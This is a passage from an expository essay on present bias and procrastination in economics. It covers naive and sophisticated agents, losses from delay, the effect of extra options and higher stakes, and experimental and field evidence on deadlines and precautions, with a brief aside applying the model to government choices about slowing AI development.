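
| Believed β | Tolerance it expects | Longest wait it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.837 | Three years | Four years | Acts within four years |
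| 0.837 to 0.883 | Two years | Three years | Never acts |
| 0.883 to 0.937 | One year | Two years | Never acts |
| 0.937 to 1 | None | One year | Never acts |

An agent that believes its β will be 0.83 is also too optimistic, but it acts like a sophisticated agent. If it believes its β will be 0.84, it acts like a fully naive agent, although it is aware of most of its present bias. The change is abrupt because the agent counts its tolerance in whole years, so a small error either leaves it unchanged or reduces it by one year.

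The effect of overconfidence can also differ between tasks. Sarver solves the cinema example again for partially naive agents with a true β of ½. If such an agent believes its β will be below 8/13, it writes the report on the second Saturday, and if it believes its β will be 5/8 (0.625) or more, it writes on the fourth. If its belief falls between these values, it writes on the first Saturday, as a time-consistent agent would. It wrongly expects that if it waits, it will write the report on the third Saturday. It discounts the cost of doing so to ½ × 8 = 4, so it prefers to accept a cost of 3 now.

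In the weekend example, by contrast, an agent with a β of ½ never writes the paper on Saturday, whatever it believes about its future β. If it believes its β will be below 8/13, it expects to put the paper off on Saturday, so it writes on Friday, which is too early. If it believes its β will be higher, it expects to write on Saturday but ends up writing on Sunday.

### How accurate must self-knowledge be?

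O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001) prove two general results about tasks with no final date. The first is that, except in a few borderline cases, an agent who would rather do a given task now than never will still do it if they overestimate their β by no more than some margin, even if they would never do it when fully naive. In the standing example this margin is about 0.037, the gap between the true β of 0.8 and the believed β of 0.837.

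The second result is that no margin is small enough for every task. For any agent that underestimates its future present bias, however slightly, there is some task that it would rather do now than never but never does. If β̂ is the β that the agent expects to have, it puts off every task whose cost c satisfies

βδv/(1 − δβ/β̂) < c < βδv/(1 − δ)

With β̂ = 1, this is the range of costs at which a naive agent puts off a precaution forever. As β̂ falls towards β, the lower bound rises towards the upper one, meeting it only when β̂ = β. With β = 0.8, δ = 0.97 and v = 1, an agent that believes its future β will be 0.81 never takes a precaution that costs between about 18.5 and 25.9. If it believes its future β will be 0.801, the range shrinks to between about 24.9 and 25.9. At a cost of 25, this second agent expects its future tolerance to be 61 years, but its tolerance is actually 62 years, and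 this one-year error stops it from ever acting. The formula does not cover every failure. An agent that believes its future β will be 0.84 also puts off a precaution that costs 10, just below its lower bound of about 10.2.

The two results are compatible because the margin of error depends on the task and on how often the agent can decide. If the agent in the standing example chooses every month, it counts its tolerance in months, and a much smaller error can remove one. The margin falls from 0.037 to less than 0.003. Frequent decisions therefore do little harm to a fully sophisticated agent, but they leave almost no room for error. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that economists could be wrong to assume complete sophistication even if people are mostly sophisticated.

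Asheim objects to how suddenly a little naivete can change behaviour. The margin of error disappears if agents may act with a fixed probability each year. An agent that believes its future β will be 0.81 then expects to act with the yearly probability that would make someone with that β indifferent between acting and waiting. Its actual β is 0.8, so every year it gives the immediate cost slightly more weight and strictly prefers to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge this, but they think such strategies are unrealistic and point out that a distant final date would rule them out.

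Asheim instead defines partial naivete as a belief that one's present preferences might last into the next period, in which case one would carry out today's plan. In his example, a task costs 1 and brings a benefit of 5 in the next period, with β = ½ and δ = 0.8. A sophisticated agent does the task with a probability of ½ in each period. This probability falls only to 4/9 if the agent thinks its preferences have a one in ten chance of lasting, but to zero if it thinks the chance is one in two. Under this definition, slight overconfidence adds a little to the expected delay, and only substantial overconfidence makes the agent wait forever.

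Overestimating one's present bias is much safer than underestimating it. If the agent in the standing example believes its β will be 0.75, it expects to act only every sixth year. But it is unwilling to wait more than three years, so it still acts within the first four, and it acts at once if it expects the next occasion to be four or more years away. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same contrast in tasks with many steps. They measure present bias by b, the factor by which an agent inflates immediate costs. An agent that overestimates b never incurs more than its believed b times the lowest possible cost. If an agent underestimates b, its cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

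## How much can be lost by delay, and do higher stakes prevent it?

A naive agent with only a slight present bias can lose the entire value of a costly task by delaying it, while a sophisticated agent with the same bias loses little. Higher stakes do not reliably protect the naive agent, because they can lead it to give up a modest task it would have done at once for an ambitious one it never starts.

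### Small losses that add up

In the standing example, a precaution costs 10 and yields 1 a year, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97. Taking it immediately gives a long-run utility of 22.33, and waiting a year reduces this by 3 per cent, or 0.67. The naive agent accepts a small loss like this every year, so it never takes the precaution and loses the whole 22.33.

A sophisticated agent knows how long it will wait, so it weighs the whole delay at once. If the delay costs L in long-run utility, the agent values that loss today at βL. In return, the cost c is no longer immediate, which is worth (1 − β)c to it. It therefore accepts a delay only if

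L < c(1 − β)/β

which is 2.5 in the standing example. Waiting three years loses 1.95 and waiting four years loses 2.56, which is why the agent's tolerance for delay is three years.

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin call a loss "small" if it is below this limit, because the limit is the most a person can lose by giving in to present bias once. The naive agent in the standing example loses almost nine times the limit.

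The limit shrinks towards zero as β approaches 1, but the naive agent's loss may not. Suppose β is 0.99 and the agent can act every month. A sophisticated agent then waits at most a month and loses about 0.06, while a naive agent never acts and loses about 22.8.

In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this result for a task that a person must do once by a deadline, assuming that no reward or cost can exceed X. The most that a sophisticated agent can lose falls to zero as β approaches 1. For a naive agent, the worst possible loss is 2X for every β below 1. No loss could be larger, since 2X is the difference between getting a reward of X at no cost and incurring a cost of X for no reward. The naive agent can move from the first outcome to the second through many delays, each of which adds little to the loss. A loss this large requires many periods and an unfavourable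 pattern of costs and rewards.

They also show that a sophisticated agent never does worse than a naive one on such a task. If the two act at different times, the sophisticated agent acts first. It does so even though it exaggerates the immediate cost, so acting then must also be better by the long-run standard.

Self-knowledge is less helpful when the reward comes first. A slight bias then harms a naive agent little but can greatly harm a sophisticated one, which expects to give in to temptation near the end and so sees less point in holding out just before that. The same reasoning, repeated for each earlier period, can lead it to give in at the start.

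### Overpaying on a longer project

Kleinberg and Oren ask how far a naive agent's total cost can exceed the minimum on a project with many steps. They represent the project as a network in which each point is a stage and each arrow is a piece of work with a cost. At each point, the agent evaluates every remaining route by adding the full cost of the next arrow to β times the cost of the rest. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, then recalculates at the next point.

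In one of their examples, β = ½ and there are three routes to the goal. Routes B and C begin with the same step:

| Route | Cost of each step | Total cost | As seen from the start | As seen after the first step of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out on route B because its first step has a low cost. It then switches to route C because the next step there also has a low cost. It ends up on the route with the highest total cost, 26, which is 1.3 times the lowest possible cost of 20.

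This ratio can grow exponentially with the number of stages. Suppose a task must be done by some final date, its cost starts at 1 and rises by 20 per cent a year, and β = 0.8. In the first year, the agent compares a cost of 1 now with 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 next year, and waits. The agent makes the same choice every year until the final date. After ten years the task costs 6.2, and after twenty it costs 38. The agent will delay in this way whenever the cost rises by less than 1/β − 1 a year, which here is 25 per cent.

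There is also a limit to how fast the cost of finishing can grow. Kleinberg and Oren prove that no single step can multiply the minimum remaining cost by more than 1/β, because the agent would not choose such a step. With β = 0.8, that cost can therefore at most roughly triple in five steps. They also prove that any network in which the agent's total cost is exponentially larger than necessary must contain a large "fan", a long chain of stages that each have their own way to the goal. Akerlof's parcel has this structure, since every morning he could either send the box or wait another day. Extreme losses therefore require many successive occasions when the agent could finish the task but puts it off.

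Kleinberg and colleagues show that a sophisticated agent never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, however large the network. With β = 0.8, its cost is at most 25 per cent above the minimum. In the task whose cost rises by 20 per cent a year, the agent waits at most one year.

We can see why by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the limit holds at every later stage. The agent chooses the step with the smallest sum of 1/β times the cost of that step and what it will really pay afterwards. For the first step of the cheapest route, this sum is at most 1/β times the cost of the whole route. The sum for the step it chooses is no larger, and the agent really pays no more than that sum, so the limit holds at this stage too.

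Sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to abandon a project after putting effort into it, can remove this protection. In *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017), an agent that foresees its present bias but not its sunk-cost bias can incur an exponentially large cost and still give up before reaching the goal.

One remedy for naive agents is to remove some chances to delay. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = ½ who must finish two projects in a three-week course. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and completing the course is worth 16. She does nothing in the first week. In the second, doing one project now and one next week seems to cost 4 + ½ × 4 = 6, while leaving both to the last week seems to cost 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week she faces a cost of 9 for a reward she values at 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher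 requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes both.

Small fees can also work. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) describes two runners with two weeks to prepare for a race. A light workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week, while a hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race itself takes 13 after two light workouts, 1 after two hard ones and 16 after one of each. Alice, whose β is just below ½, chooses light workouts, for a total of 15. Bob is less biased, with a β just above ½, and plans two hard workouts, for a total of 13. In the second week he switches to a light one, which brings his total to 20. A switching fee equivalent to 0.5 units of effort would keep him to his plan.

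Whoever sets such a fee will rarely know a person's exact β. The reward for finishing may then have to be larger to keep everyone from quitting, but Albers and Kraft prove that it never has to be more than twice what a single known β would require.

### Whose preferences count?

Judging by long-run utility means overruling the present self's wish to wait. Some economists who study saving, including Laibson, have avoided choosing between a person's present and future selves by using a Pareto rule. Under this rule, one course of action is better than another only if at least one period's self prefers it and no period's self prefers the other.

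In the standing example, the rule agrees with long-run utility about indefinite delay. The agent in year 1 values acting at 15.87 and never acting at 0. If it acts, its later selves enjoy the benefits without having to pay, which is worth 26.87 to each of them, compared with 0 if it never acts. The two standards disagree only about short delays:

| Instead of acting in year 1, the agent acts in | Long-run utility lost | Does any year's self prefer this? |
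|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.67 | Yes, the self in year 1 |
| Year 4 | 1.95 | Yes, the self in year 1 |
| Year 5 | 2.56 | No |
| Never | 22.33 | No |

O'Donoghue and Rabin think the Pareto rule is too cautious. They compare a free task that yields 1 in every later period with a task that costs a trillion and yields 1.01. The free task is clearly better, but the rule does not rank it higher, because once the trillion is spent, every later self would rather have the extra 0.01.

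Asheim objects to both standards. He considers long-run utility paternalistic if it treats β as a defect in the person's judgement. One can instead defend it as the person's view before they have to make any decision, but he doubts that this first self should overrule all the later ones. He objects to the Pareto rule because it relies on how people judge costs they have already borne. In his example, a task has a cost of 1 and brings a benefit of 5 in the next period. Someone who did it in period 2 will be glad in period 3 that they did not do it earlier, because the benefit is still to come. Even a time-consistent person's selves would disagree in this way.

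Asheim's own rule compares strategies at every point where the agent might still have to decide, and counts only future payoffs. A strategy is better if it is at least as good at all of these points and strictly better at one or more. By this rule, naivete is harmful. In his example, the sophisticated agent's strategy of acting with a probability of ½ is worth 1 to the agent whenever it has to decide. A sufficiently naive agent never acts, which is worth 0.

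But Asheim's rule does not always favour acting at once. In his example, the agent values acting now at 1 and a binding commitment to act in the next period at 1.2, so the commitment is better. He considers it irrelevant that the agent will regret the commitment when the time comes. He thinks the problem is naivete and the lack of a way to commit, not the preferences themselves. In the standing example, his rule would favour binding oneself to take the precaution next year, worth 17.33, over taking it now, worth 15.87. Long-run utility favours taking it now, by 0.67.

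The choice among the three standards depends partly on what present bias is. If today's cost only looks larger than it is, as Akerlof thought, the wish to wait rests on a mistake and deserves little weight. If the agent really cares more about the present, the objection to using long-run utility as the standard is stronger. In the standing example, however, all three standards rank acting now above never acting, so indefinite delay is a mistake whichever we choose.

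### A better option that leads to nothing

So far, the agent has usually had only one task. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin let the agent choose one task from several. They find that adding an attractive option can make a naive agent do nothing.

Suppose the agent can take either a modest measure, which costs 0.5 and yields 1 a year, or an ambitious one, which costs 20 and yields 1.6 a year. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97 as before, it values its options as follows:

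| | Modest, now | Modest, next year | Ambitious, now | Ambitious, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benefits | 25.37 | 24.70 | 21.39 | 24.63 |
| Benefits doubled | 51.23 | 49.79 | 62.77 | 64.77 |

With the original benefits, the agent takes the modest measure at once. If both benefits double, it prefers to take the ambitious measure next year. It makes the same plan every year, so it never takes either measure. If only the modest measure had been available, the agent would have taken it at once, because 51.23 is more than 49.79. Doubling the benefits therefore reduces the agent's long-run utility from 31.8 to zero.

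This happens because the agent uses different comparisons to decide what to do and when to do it. To decide what to do, it compares the measures' total benefits over all future years, less their costs, so small yearly differences add up to a lot. To decide when to act, it compares the cost with the benefit it would lose by waiting one year. As with a single precaution, it waits if the cost is more than βδ/(1 − βδ), or about 3.46, times the yearly benefit. After doubling, the modest measure costs a quarter of its yearly benefit, well below this threshold. The ambitious measure is better overall but costs 6.25 times its yearly benefit, so the agent puts it off.

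O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that higher stakes can make people procrastinate more, and they use retirement savings as an example. Someone has $10,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent. They could easily move it to one that pays 6 per cent or, with some research, find one that pays 6.2 per cent. After 30 years, the three accounts would hold about $13,500, $57,400 and $60,800. A naive saver may keep planning to look for the best account and leave the money where it is. If they do this for all 30 years, they lose about $44,000 by holding out for an extra $3,400. With only $1,000 to invest, the same person might move it to the 6 per cent account at once.

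The effect requires present bias, naivete and a choice of options. A time-consistent agent facing the doubled benefits takes the ambitious measure immediately, and a sophisticated agent takes it within three years. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that extra options never make a fully sophisticated agent delay indefinitely. But for an agent with any naivete, there is always some option that would stop it from acting if added.

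### Do higher stakes help?

With only one task, higher benefits make a naive agent more likely to do it, because each year of delay loses more. With several tasks, higher benefits can also make the agent switch to a more demanding one. In the example, the agent stops acting once both benefits rise by a little over 5 per cent. It starts again only when they reach about 3.6 times their original level, and then it takes the ambitious measure at once.

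A more patient agent may also do less. If δ rises from 0.97 to 0.98 while the benefits stay the same, the agent plans the ambitious measure every year but takes neither measure. Raising δ further doesn't help, because at any δ an agent with β = 0.8 puts off a measure whose yearly benefit is less than a quarter of its cost, and here the benefit is only 8 per cent of the cost.

O'Donoghue and Rabin find that patience can be especially harmful when extra effort always brings further but diminishing gains. A very patient agent then plans an enormous effort for small improvements that last forever, but if it is even slightly naive, it does nothing.

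Raising every benefit by the same amount is less likely to cause procrastination than raising them all by the same percentage. If each measure yields an extra 1 a year, the modest one yields 2 and the ambitious one 2.6. The ambitious measure's advantage is still 0.6 a year, and the agent takes the modest measure at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a large enough increase of this kind always ends the procrastination. They claim only that people can procrastinate on important tasks, not that people usually put off their most important tasks the longest.

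Kleinberg and colleagues found that a larger reward can deter even a sophisticated agent from a project with several stages. Suppose β = ½, so immediate costs count twice as much as later ones, and the first stage costs 7. After that, the agent can finish in one stage that costs 10, or in two stages that cost 2 and then 14.

- **If the reward is 26,** the agent knows that it would give up before the final stage, where 14 would feel like 28. It would therefore pay the 10. From the start, the project looks like 14 + 10 = 24, so it goes ahead.
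- **If the reward is 29,** it would be willing to complete the final stage. After the first stage it would therefore choose to pay 2 and then 14, which would look like 4 + 14 = 18, rather than 20 for paying the 10 at once. From the start, the project now looks like 14 + 2 + 14 = 30, so it never begins.

### Starting with the modest option

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the agent's choice is final, but people can often start with a quick fix and improve on it later. A homeowner can cover a leaking roof with a tarpaulin before repairing it properly. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect this option to make people less likely to do nothing, but also less likely to finish the job, because each further delay does less damage once the tarpaulin is on.

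Both effects appear in the example if the agent can take the modest measure now and replace it with the ambitious one later, still at a cost of 20. With doubled benefits, the agent takes the modest measure at once, where it would otherwise have done nothing. It plans to upgrade next year but never does, because the upgrade would add only 1.2 a year. With quadrupled benefits, it would take the ambitious measure at once if its choice were final. If it can upgrade later, it takes the modest one and keeps it forever, so its long-run utility is 129 instead of 187.

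A naive government might face a similar choice between a modest AI slowdown, such as longer testing between models, and a comprehensive pause that several states join and verify. If it treats them as alternatives, it may keep planning the pause and do neither, even if it would have adopted the slowdown had nobody proposed the pause. Learning that the risks are greater than it thought could make this more likely, because the pause would look more worthwhile. Treating the slowdown as a first step would make it easier to begin, but it might also make the government less likely to go further, especially if the slowdown removed much of the risk. The comparison assumes that the government could start either measure at any time. If other states have not yet agreed to a pause, or nobody can yet verify one, even a time-consistent government might have good reason to wait.

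## Do people put off precautions in this way, and what gets them to act?

People put off unpleasant work when they would have to start it immediately, and in experiments they underestimate, on average, how much they will put off. It is harder to show that this is why they neglect real precautions, because people may delay in the same way when they forget, lack money or are sensibly waiting for a better moment. Deadlines and penalties can get people to act, but a badly timed deadline can reduce how much work they do.

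### How strong is present bias?

A direct way to estimate β is to ask people to make the same choice twice, first in advance and then on the day. The estimate depends heavily on what they are choosing between. According to *Temptation* (2024), a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer found no present bias in choices about money. For unpleasant work, it put the average β between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on how the researchers corrected for bias in the studies.

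Money is a poor test of present bias because people need not spend it on the day they receive it, and those who have to wait for it can often draw on savings. Thaler's questions about $15 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Dull work is a better test because it is unpleasant while people are doing it. Precautions also differ in when people feel the loss. A household with savings can pay for flood barriers and spread the loss over years of slightly lower spending, while a household without savings has to give something up this month.

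Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, studied 100 people over seven weeks. They asked participants how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for immediate work than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. The β, δ formula predicts this drop between immediate and later work.

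Augenblick and Rabin also asked the participants to predict their later choices. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, they understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. For a β of 0.83, this means they expected their future β to be about 0.97 to 0.985, so they were close to fully naive.

A more recent experiment found much more self-knowledge. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, recruited 138 people online for three consecutive days and analysed the data of 80. Each day, participants chose how much transcription to do that day and on any remaining days, at five rates of pay. On the first two days they also predicted their later choices. All the pay arrived on the third evening, so the researchers could vary when people worked without changing when they were paid.

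Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted that the difference would be 10 per cent. Cerrone and colleagues estimate a β for effort of 0.70 to 0.79 and an expected β of 0.80 to 0.88. For money, their estimates of β range from 0.95 to 1.09 and do not differ significantly from 1. Only 47 of the 80 participants showed present bias over effort, and the rest showed none or the opposite bias.

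| | β for effort | β that people expect to have |
|---|---|---|
| Imai, Rutter and Camerer's meta-analysis | 0.90 to 0.99 | – |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | about 0.97 to 0.985 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

The two experiments reached different results on how aware people are of their present bias, and the obvious differences in method do not explain why. Augenblick and Rabin assumed that people have the same β for money as for effort. When Cerrone and colleagues applied the same assumption to their own data, participants looked more self-aware, so dropping it from Augenblick and Rabin's analysis should widen the gap between the results. Augenblick and Rabin also reminded people of their predictions before the final choice. This might have encouraged people to stick to those predictions, which should also have made them look more self-aware.

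Neither figure is very secure. In the simpler of the two analyses by Cerrone and colleagues, the gap between actual and predicted choices is not statistically significant, so that analysis does not rule out full awareness. They also dropped the participants whose answers were least consistent and did not preregister their analysis plan.

The disagreement does not change the outcome in the standing example, where a precaution costs 10 and yields 1 a year. An agent with Augenblick and Rabin's estimates would never take the precaution. Neither would an agent with the estimates of Cerrone and colleagues, whether we pair the two lower figures or the two higher ones. The agent in the second case foresees more than half of its present bias, but not enough of it to take the precaution.

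The meta-analysis leaves more room for doubt, because a naive agent that decides once a year takes the precaution at once if its β is above about 0.94. But in the transcription experiments, "now" was a single day. If a precaution takes one day and can be done on any day, a naive agent with a β of 0.99 would put it off forever if it cost more than about 0.27, or roughly a quarter of what it yields in a year. A weak bias is therefore enough to delay a short, unpleasant job. The experiments are much less informative about costs that last for months.

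### Do naive people delay more?

O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that a naive agent never does a costly task earlier than a sophisticated agent with the same β. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested this prediction and found the opposite.

Cerrone and Lades asked students at a British university to stuff letters into envelopes on one of three consecutive Tuesdays. The job grew from 20 letters on the first Tuesday to 35 on the second and 60 on the third. Everyone who did it received £8, one week after the last Tuesday. Cerrone and Lades estimated each student's present bias, β, from choices about money and asked whether they were the kind of person who delays things. They classed present-biased students who said yes as sophisticated and those who said no as naive.

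Of the 125 students with usable data, 18 were naive by this measure and 31 were sophisticated. Thirteen of the naive students did the job on the first Tuesday, compared with 12 of the sophisticated ones. Three sophisticated students never did it.

The result fits the model poorly, mainly because of the sophisticated group. If effort is proportional to the number of letters, a naive agent on the first Tuesday compares 20 with 35β and waits only if β is below 0.57. The naive students had an average β of 0.75, so most of them should have acted at once, as they did. Under the same assumption, a sophisticated agent would wait only if β were below a third. The average in that group was 0.65, yet 19 of the 31 waited. Counting the journey to the session as part of the effort would make waiting more attractive, but it is hard to say by how much.

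The "naive" students also forecast their own behaviour well. With the Tuesdays numbered 1 to 3, they expected to do the job at 1.39 on average and did it at 1.44. They may have said they seldom put things off because it was true.

Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit explains the result. Among the sophisticated students, 97 per cent reported having procrastinated in the previous four months, compared with 56 per cent of the naive ones. People who often procrastinate may learn that they do and carry on anyway. The model compares the two types at the same β, but in practice people who know about their present bias may have more of it.

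### Why a late date proves little

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only when someone did a task, and doing it at the last minute doesn't prove that the person procrastinated. If a task is harder on some days than others, a time-consistent person will also wait for an easy day, and will become less choosy as the deadline approaches.

Take two people who must each pay a bill today or tomorrow. The effort involved depends on how busy they are.

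- **The first is time-consistent.** The effort is equally likely to be 4 or 8 on either day, so she expects 6 tomorrow. She pays today if today's effort is 4.
- **The second has a β of ½.** The effort is equally likely to be 2 or 8, so he expects 5 tomorrow, which feels like 2.5. He pays today if today's effort is 2.

Each of them pays on the first day half the time, so we cannot tell them apart from the dates of payment alone. If we also knew their costs, we could tell that the second person is present-biased, because he would still wait if today's effort were 3.

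Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that this problem is general. They consider a task with a deadline and a payoff drawn at random from the same distribution each day. Whatever a person's β, the chance that they do the task on a given day, if they have not already done it, never falls as the deadline approaches. Any pattern of this kind is also consistent with any β and δ, for both sophisticated and fully naive agents, because for each combination some payoff distribution would produce it. Even an observer who knew the exact chance of completion on every day could learn nothing about β without making assumptions about the costs.

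One example is a parking fine that a driver must pay within 30 days. The example compares a time-consistent driver with a sophisticated one whose β is 0.8 and whose costs have a slightly different probability distribution. If the fine is still unpaid on the last day, each driver has just over a 73 per cent chance of paying it. Their daily chances never differ by more than half a percentage point.

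Researchers usually get round the problem by assuming a particular mathematical shape for the distribution of costs. Heidhues and Strack show how much the choice of shape matters. They imagine a time-consistent person, with β = 1, who has five periods to do a task. The analyst knows the average payoff, how much it varies and the value of δ, but has to guess the shape. If the analyst also assumes that the person is naive, the best estimate of β comes out as follows:

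| Shape that the analyst assumes | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

With a normal distribution, the estimate fits the data so closely that the analyst would have little reason to suspect a mistake. More data may not help. In a variant where the person really is naive with a β of 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as periods are added.

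In one field study, Brown and Previtero classed people who chose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators, and looked for similar behaviour in their other financial decisions. In another, Frakes and Wasserman studied patent examiners who rushed to meet their quotas at the last moment. They inferred present bias from the rush, but assumed that examining a patent was equally burdensome every day. If some days were much busier than others, part of the rush could have come from examiners sensibly waiting for quieter days.

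### Health checks, pensions and floods

Precautions raise further difficulties, because people may fail to take them for reasons unrelated to timing. A woman who has not had a mammogram may have forgotten the invitation or may dread the result. Someone with untreated high blood pressure may feel well and think the risk is small, or may be unable to afford the tablets. A worker who has not joined a pension scheme may never have read the letter about it. A family that has not protected its house against flooding may think a flood unlikely or lack the money.

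We cannot tell why people delayed just from which remedy works. In the standing example, a naive agent would take the precaution if a subsidy cut the cost from 10 to 3, or if new information raised its estimate of the yearly benefit from 1 to 3. So a subsidy's success is not proof that people lacked money, nor is an information campaign's success proof that they had underestimated the risk.

Default enrolment, in which an employer signs workers up for a pension unless they object, is similarly ambiguous as evidence of procrastination. Because it removes the effort of joining, it should raise membership among workers who were procrastinating, but also among those who forgot or never paid attention.

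Reminders are a little more informative, since they do not make the task easier. Heidhues and Strack exclude forgetting by assuming that people get a reminder in every period, but they cite field research on reminders to pay parking fines and book dental check-ups. A response to a reminder suggests that forgetting played some part. Present bias may still have contributed, because a person who puts something off until tomorrow has another chance to forget it.

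We can separate the reasons better by asking people to commit themselves to a later date and then watching what they do when it arrives. In the simplest cases, we would expect the following:

| Why the person has not acted | Willing to act today? | Willing to plan it for next month? | Acts next month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive present bias | No | Yes | No, and plans a new date |
| Forgetting | Yes, once asked | Yes | Only with a reminder |
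| Lack of money | No | Only if they expect to have the money | Only if the money arrives |
| Low estimate of the risk | No | No | No |
| An unusually busy week | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the first person changes their mind when nothing but the date has changed. In practice, an observer would have to check that the second month was not also unusually busy.

### Evidence that does reveal present bias

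The transcription experiments can test for present bias because the researchers know what people chose in advance and what they chose on the day. But Cerrone and colleagues cite a result by Strack and Taubinsky that a change of mind between two options always has other possible explanations, such as people learning something in between. Researchers can get better evidence by measuring how strongly people prefer each option, for example by varying the pay.

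Asking people to predict their behaviour is a more direct test of whether they know they are present-biased than watching what they do. Someone who expects to do ten tasks tomorrow and then does eight has misjudged something. Researchers can pay people for accurate predictions, but the payment has to be small. People who know they are present-biased can use a large payment as a commitment, by predicting a lot of work and then doing it to earn the bonus. Cerrone and colleagues paid 20p if one randomly chosen prediction was close enough. They also describe an experiment by Fedyk in which people predicted the present bias of others better than their own.

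A third kind of evidence is people's willingness to give up options. Someone who pays to restrict their own later choices must expect to choose badly, and neither poverty nor a low estimate of the risk explains this. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) cites several studies in which products with some form of commitment led people to save more. This is better evidence of present bias than the effect of default enrolment, at least for savers who chose the commitment knowing what it was.

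A lack of demand for commitment is much weaker evidence, since naive people see no need for commitment and sophisticated people may think it would take away too much flexibility. Cerrone and colleagues also report that, in a 2022 study by Carrera and co-authors, making people more aware of their present bias could reduce their demand for commitment. Some people who sign up for a commitment may therefore be making a mistake.

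Heidhues and Strack propose another method, which is to ask people each day what they would pay to be rid of the task or to keep the chance of doing it later. As the deadline approaches, the value of waiting should fall quickly if someone is waiting for a more convenient day, and more slowly if they are waiting because of present bias. The method needs a lot of data. In their example of a time-consistent person, five periods of answers are consistent with any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the analyst knows δ. Twenty periods are enough to determine β, but only if the analyst knows δ.

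Heidhues and Strack's impossibility result applies only to tasks where delay causes no loss in itself before the deadline, such as paying a parking fine. A precaution like the one in the standing example brings benefits as soon as someone takes it, so a sophisticated person might reveal their present bias by asking for an early deadline. They think such a person would usually pay very little for one, which would make the bias hard to detect in real data.

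### Do deadlines help?

In theory, a deadline can get a naive agent to act. If the chance to take the precaution in the standing example lapses after the third year, the agent waits two years and then acts, losing 1.32 in long-run utility instead of the full 22.33. But if the precaution cost 30, the agent would not take it even at the last chance.

The best-known evidence comes from two studies that Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published in 2002, one of executives writing papers for a course and the other of people proofreading. When participants could choose their own deadlines, 73 per cent in the first study and all in the second set at least one before the end. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people did worst when their only deadline was at the end.

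Bisin and Hyndman obtained the original data and found the results less clear. In the first study, the students who set their own deadlines had significantly higher final grades, but those grades included other work, and the difference was not significant on the papers the deadlines applied to. In the second study, people did perform better with deadlines, though they disliked the task more.

In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, which included the repeated task described earlier, students in New York had to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words in their own time. One group of 81 students had a week to do one list for $20. Another group of 197 had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Some students had only the final deadline, some could set earlier ones for themselves, and some of those with three lists were given evenly spaced deadlines. A student who missed a deadline lost the payment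 for that list.

Among those who could set their own deadlines, 31 per cent did so for the single list, and between 33 and 62 per cent did so for the first of three lists, depending on the session. But the deadlines did not help them finish:

| | Only the final deadline | Evenly spaced deadlines | Could set their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single list completed | 45.6% | – | 57.1% |
| Three lists, share completed | 47.0% | 40.6% | 36.8% |

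The difference for the single list is not statistically significant. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer than those who had only a final deadline.

The way students worked may explain this. Many of those with evenly spaced deadlines finished just before each one. When the first two lists came due, the group with these deadlines had completed at least as many of them as the students without deadlines, who could keep working and eventually overtook them. Many students also started shortly before a deadline and made a mistake. The software showed that the list contained an error but not where it was, and they had no time to try again. Those who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next.

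Bisin and Hyndman conclude that the students overestimated their ability to complete the lists and to persevere after a failure. This overconfidence is separate from present bias, and it does more harm when a deadline is strict. Ariely and Wertenbroch's deadlines were softer, so missing one did less harm.

Bisin and Hyndman also used the students' survey answers to predict who would set deadlines, and classed those likely to do so as present-biased. This group, about 42 per cent of the students, finished the single list later than the others. They were no slower with three lists, so Bisin and Hyndman think those who set deadlines had underestimated their own self-control.

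This classification depends on a link between deadlines and present bias that does not always hold. In the 2019 version of their paper, Heidhues and Strack show that if costs follow the same odds every day and delay does no harm in itself, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, because an extra day only gives them another chance of a low cost. Students who ask for deadlines must therefore expect their costs to change over time, or have preferences that the β, δ formula does not capture. The method may also miss many present-biased students who set no deadline.

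### Penalties that rise with delay

A deadline is an extreme kind of penalty, since delay carries no penalty until a certain date and the maximum penalty after it. In another 1999 paper, on incentives for procrastinators, O'Donoghue and Rabin found that the best penalty usually rises as the delay gets longer if the burden of a task varies and the person setting the penalty does not know how large that burden is likely to be.

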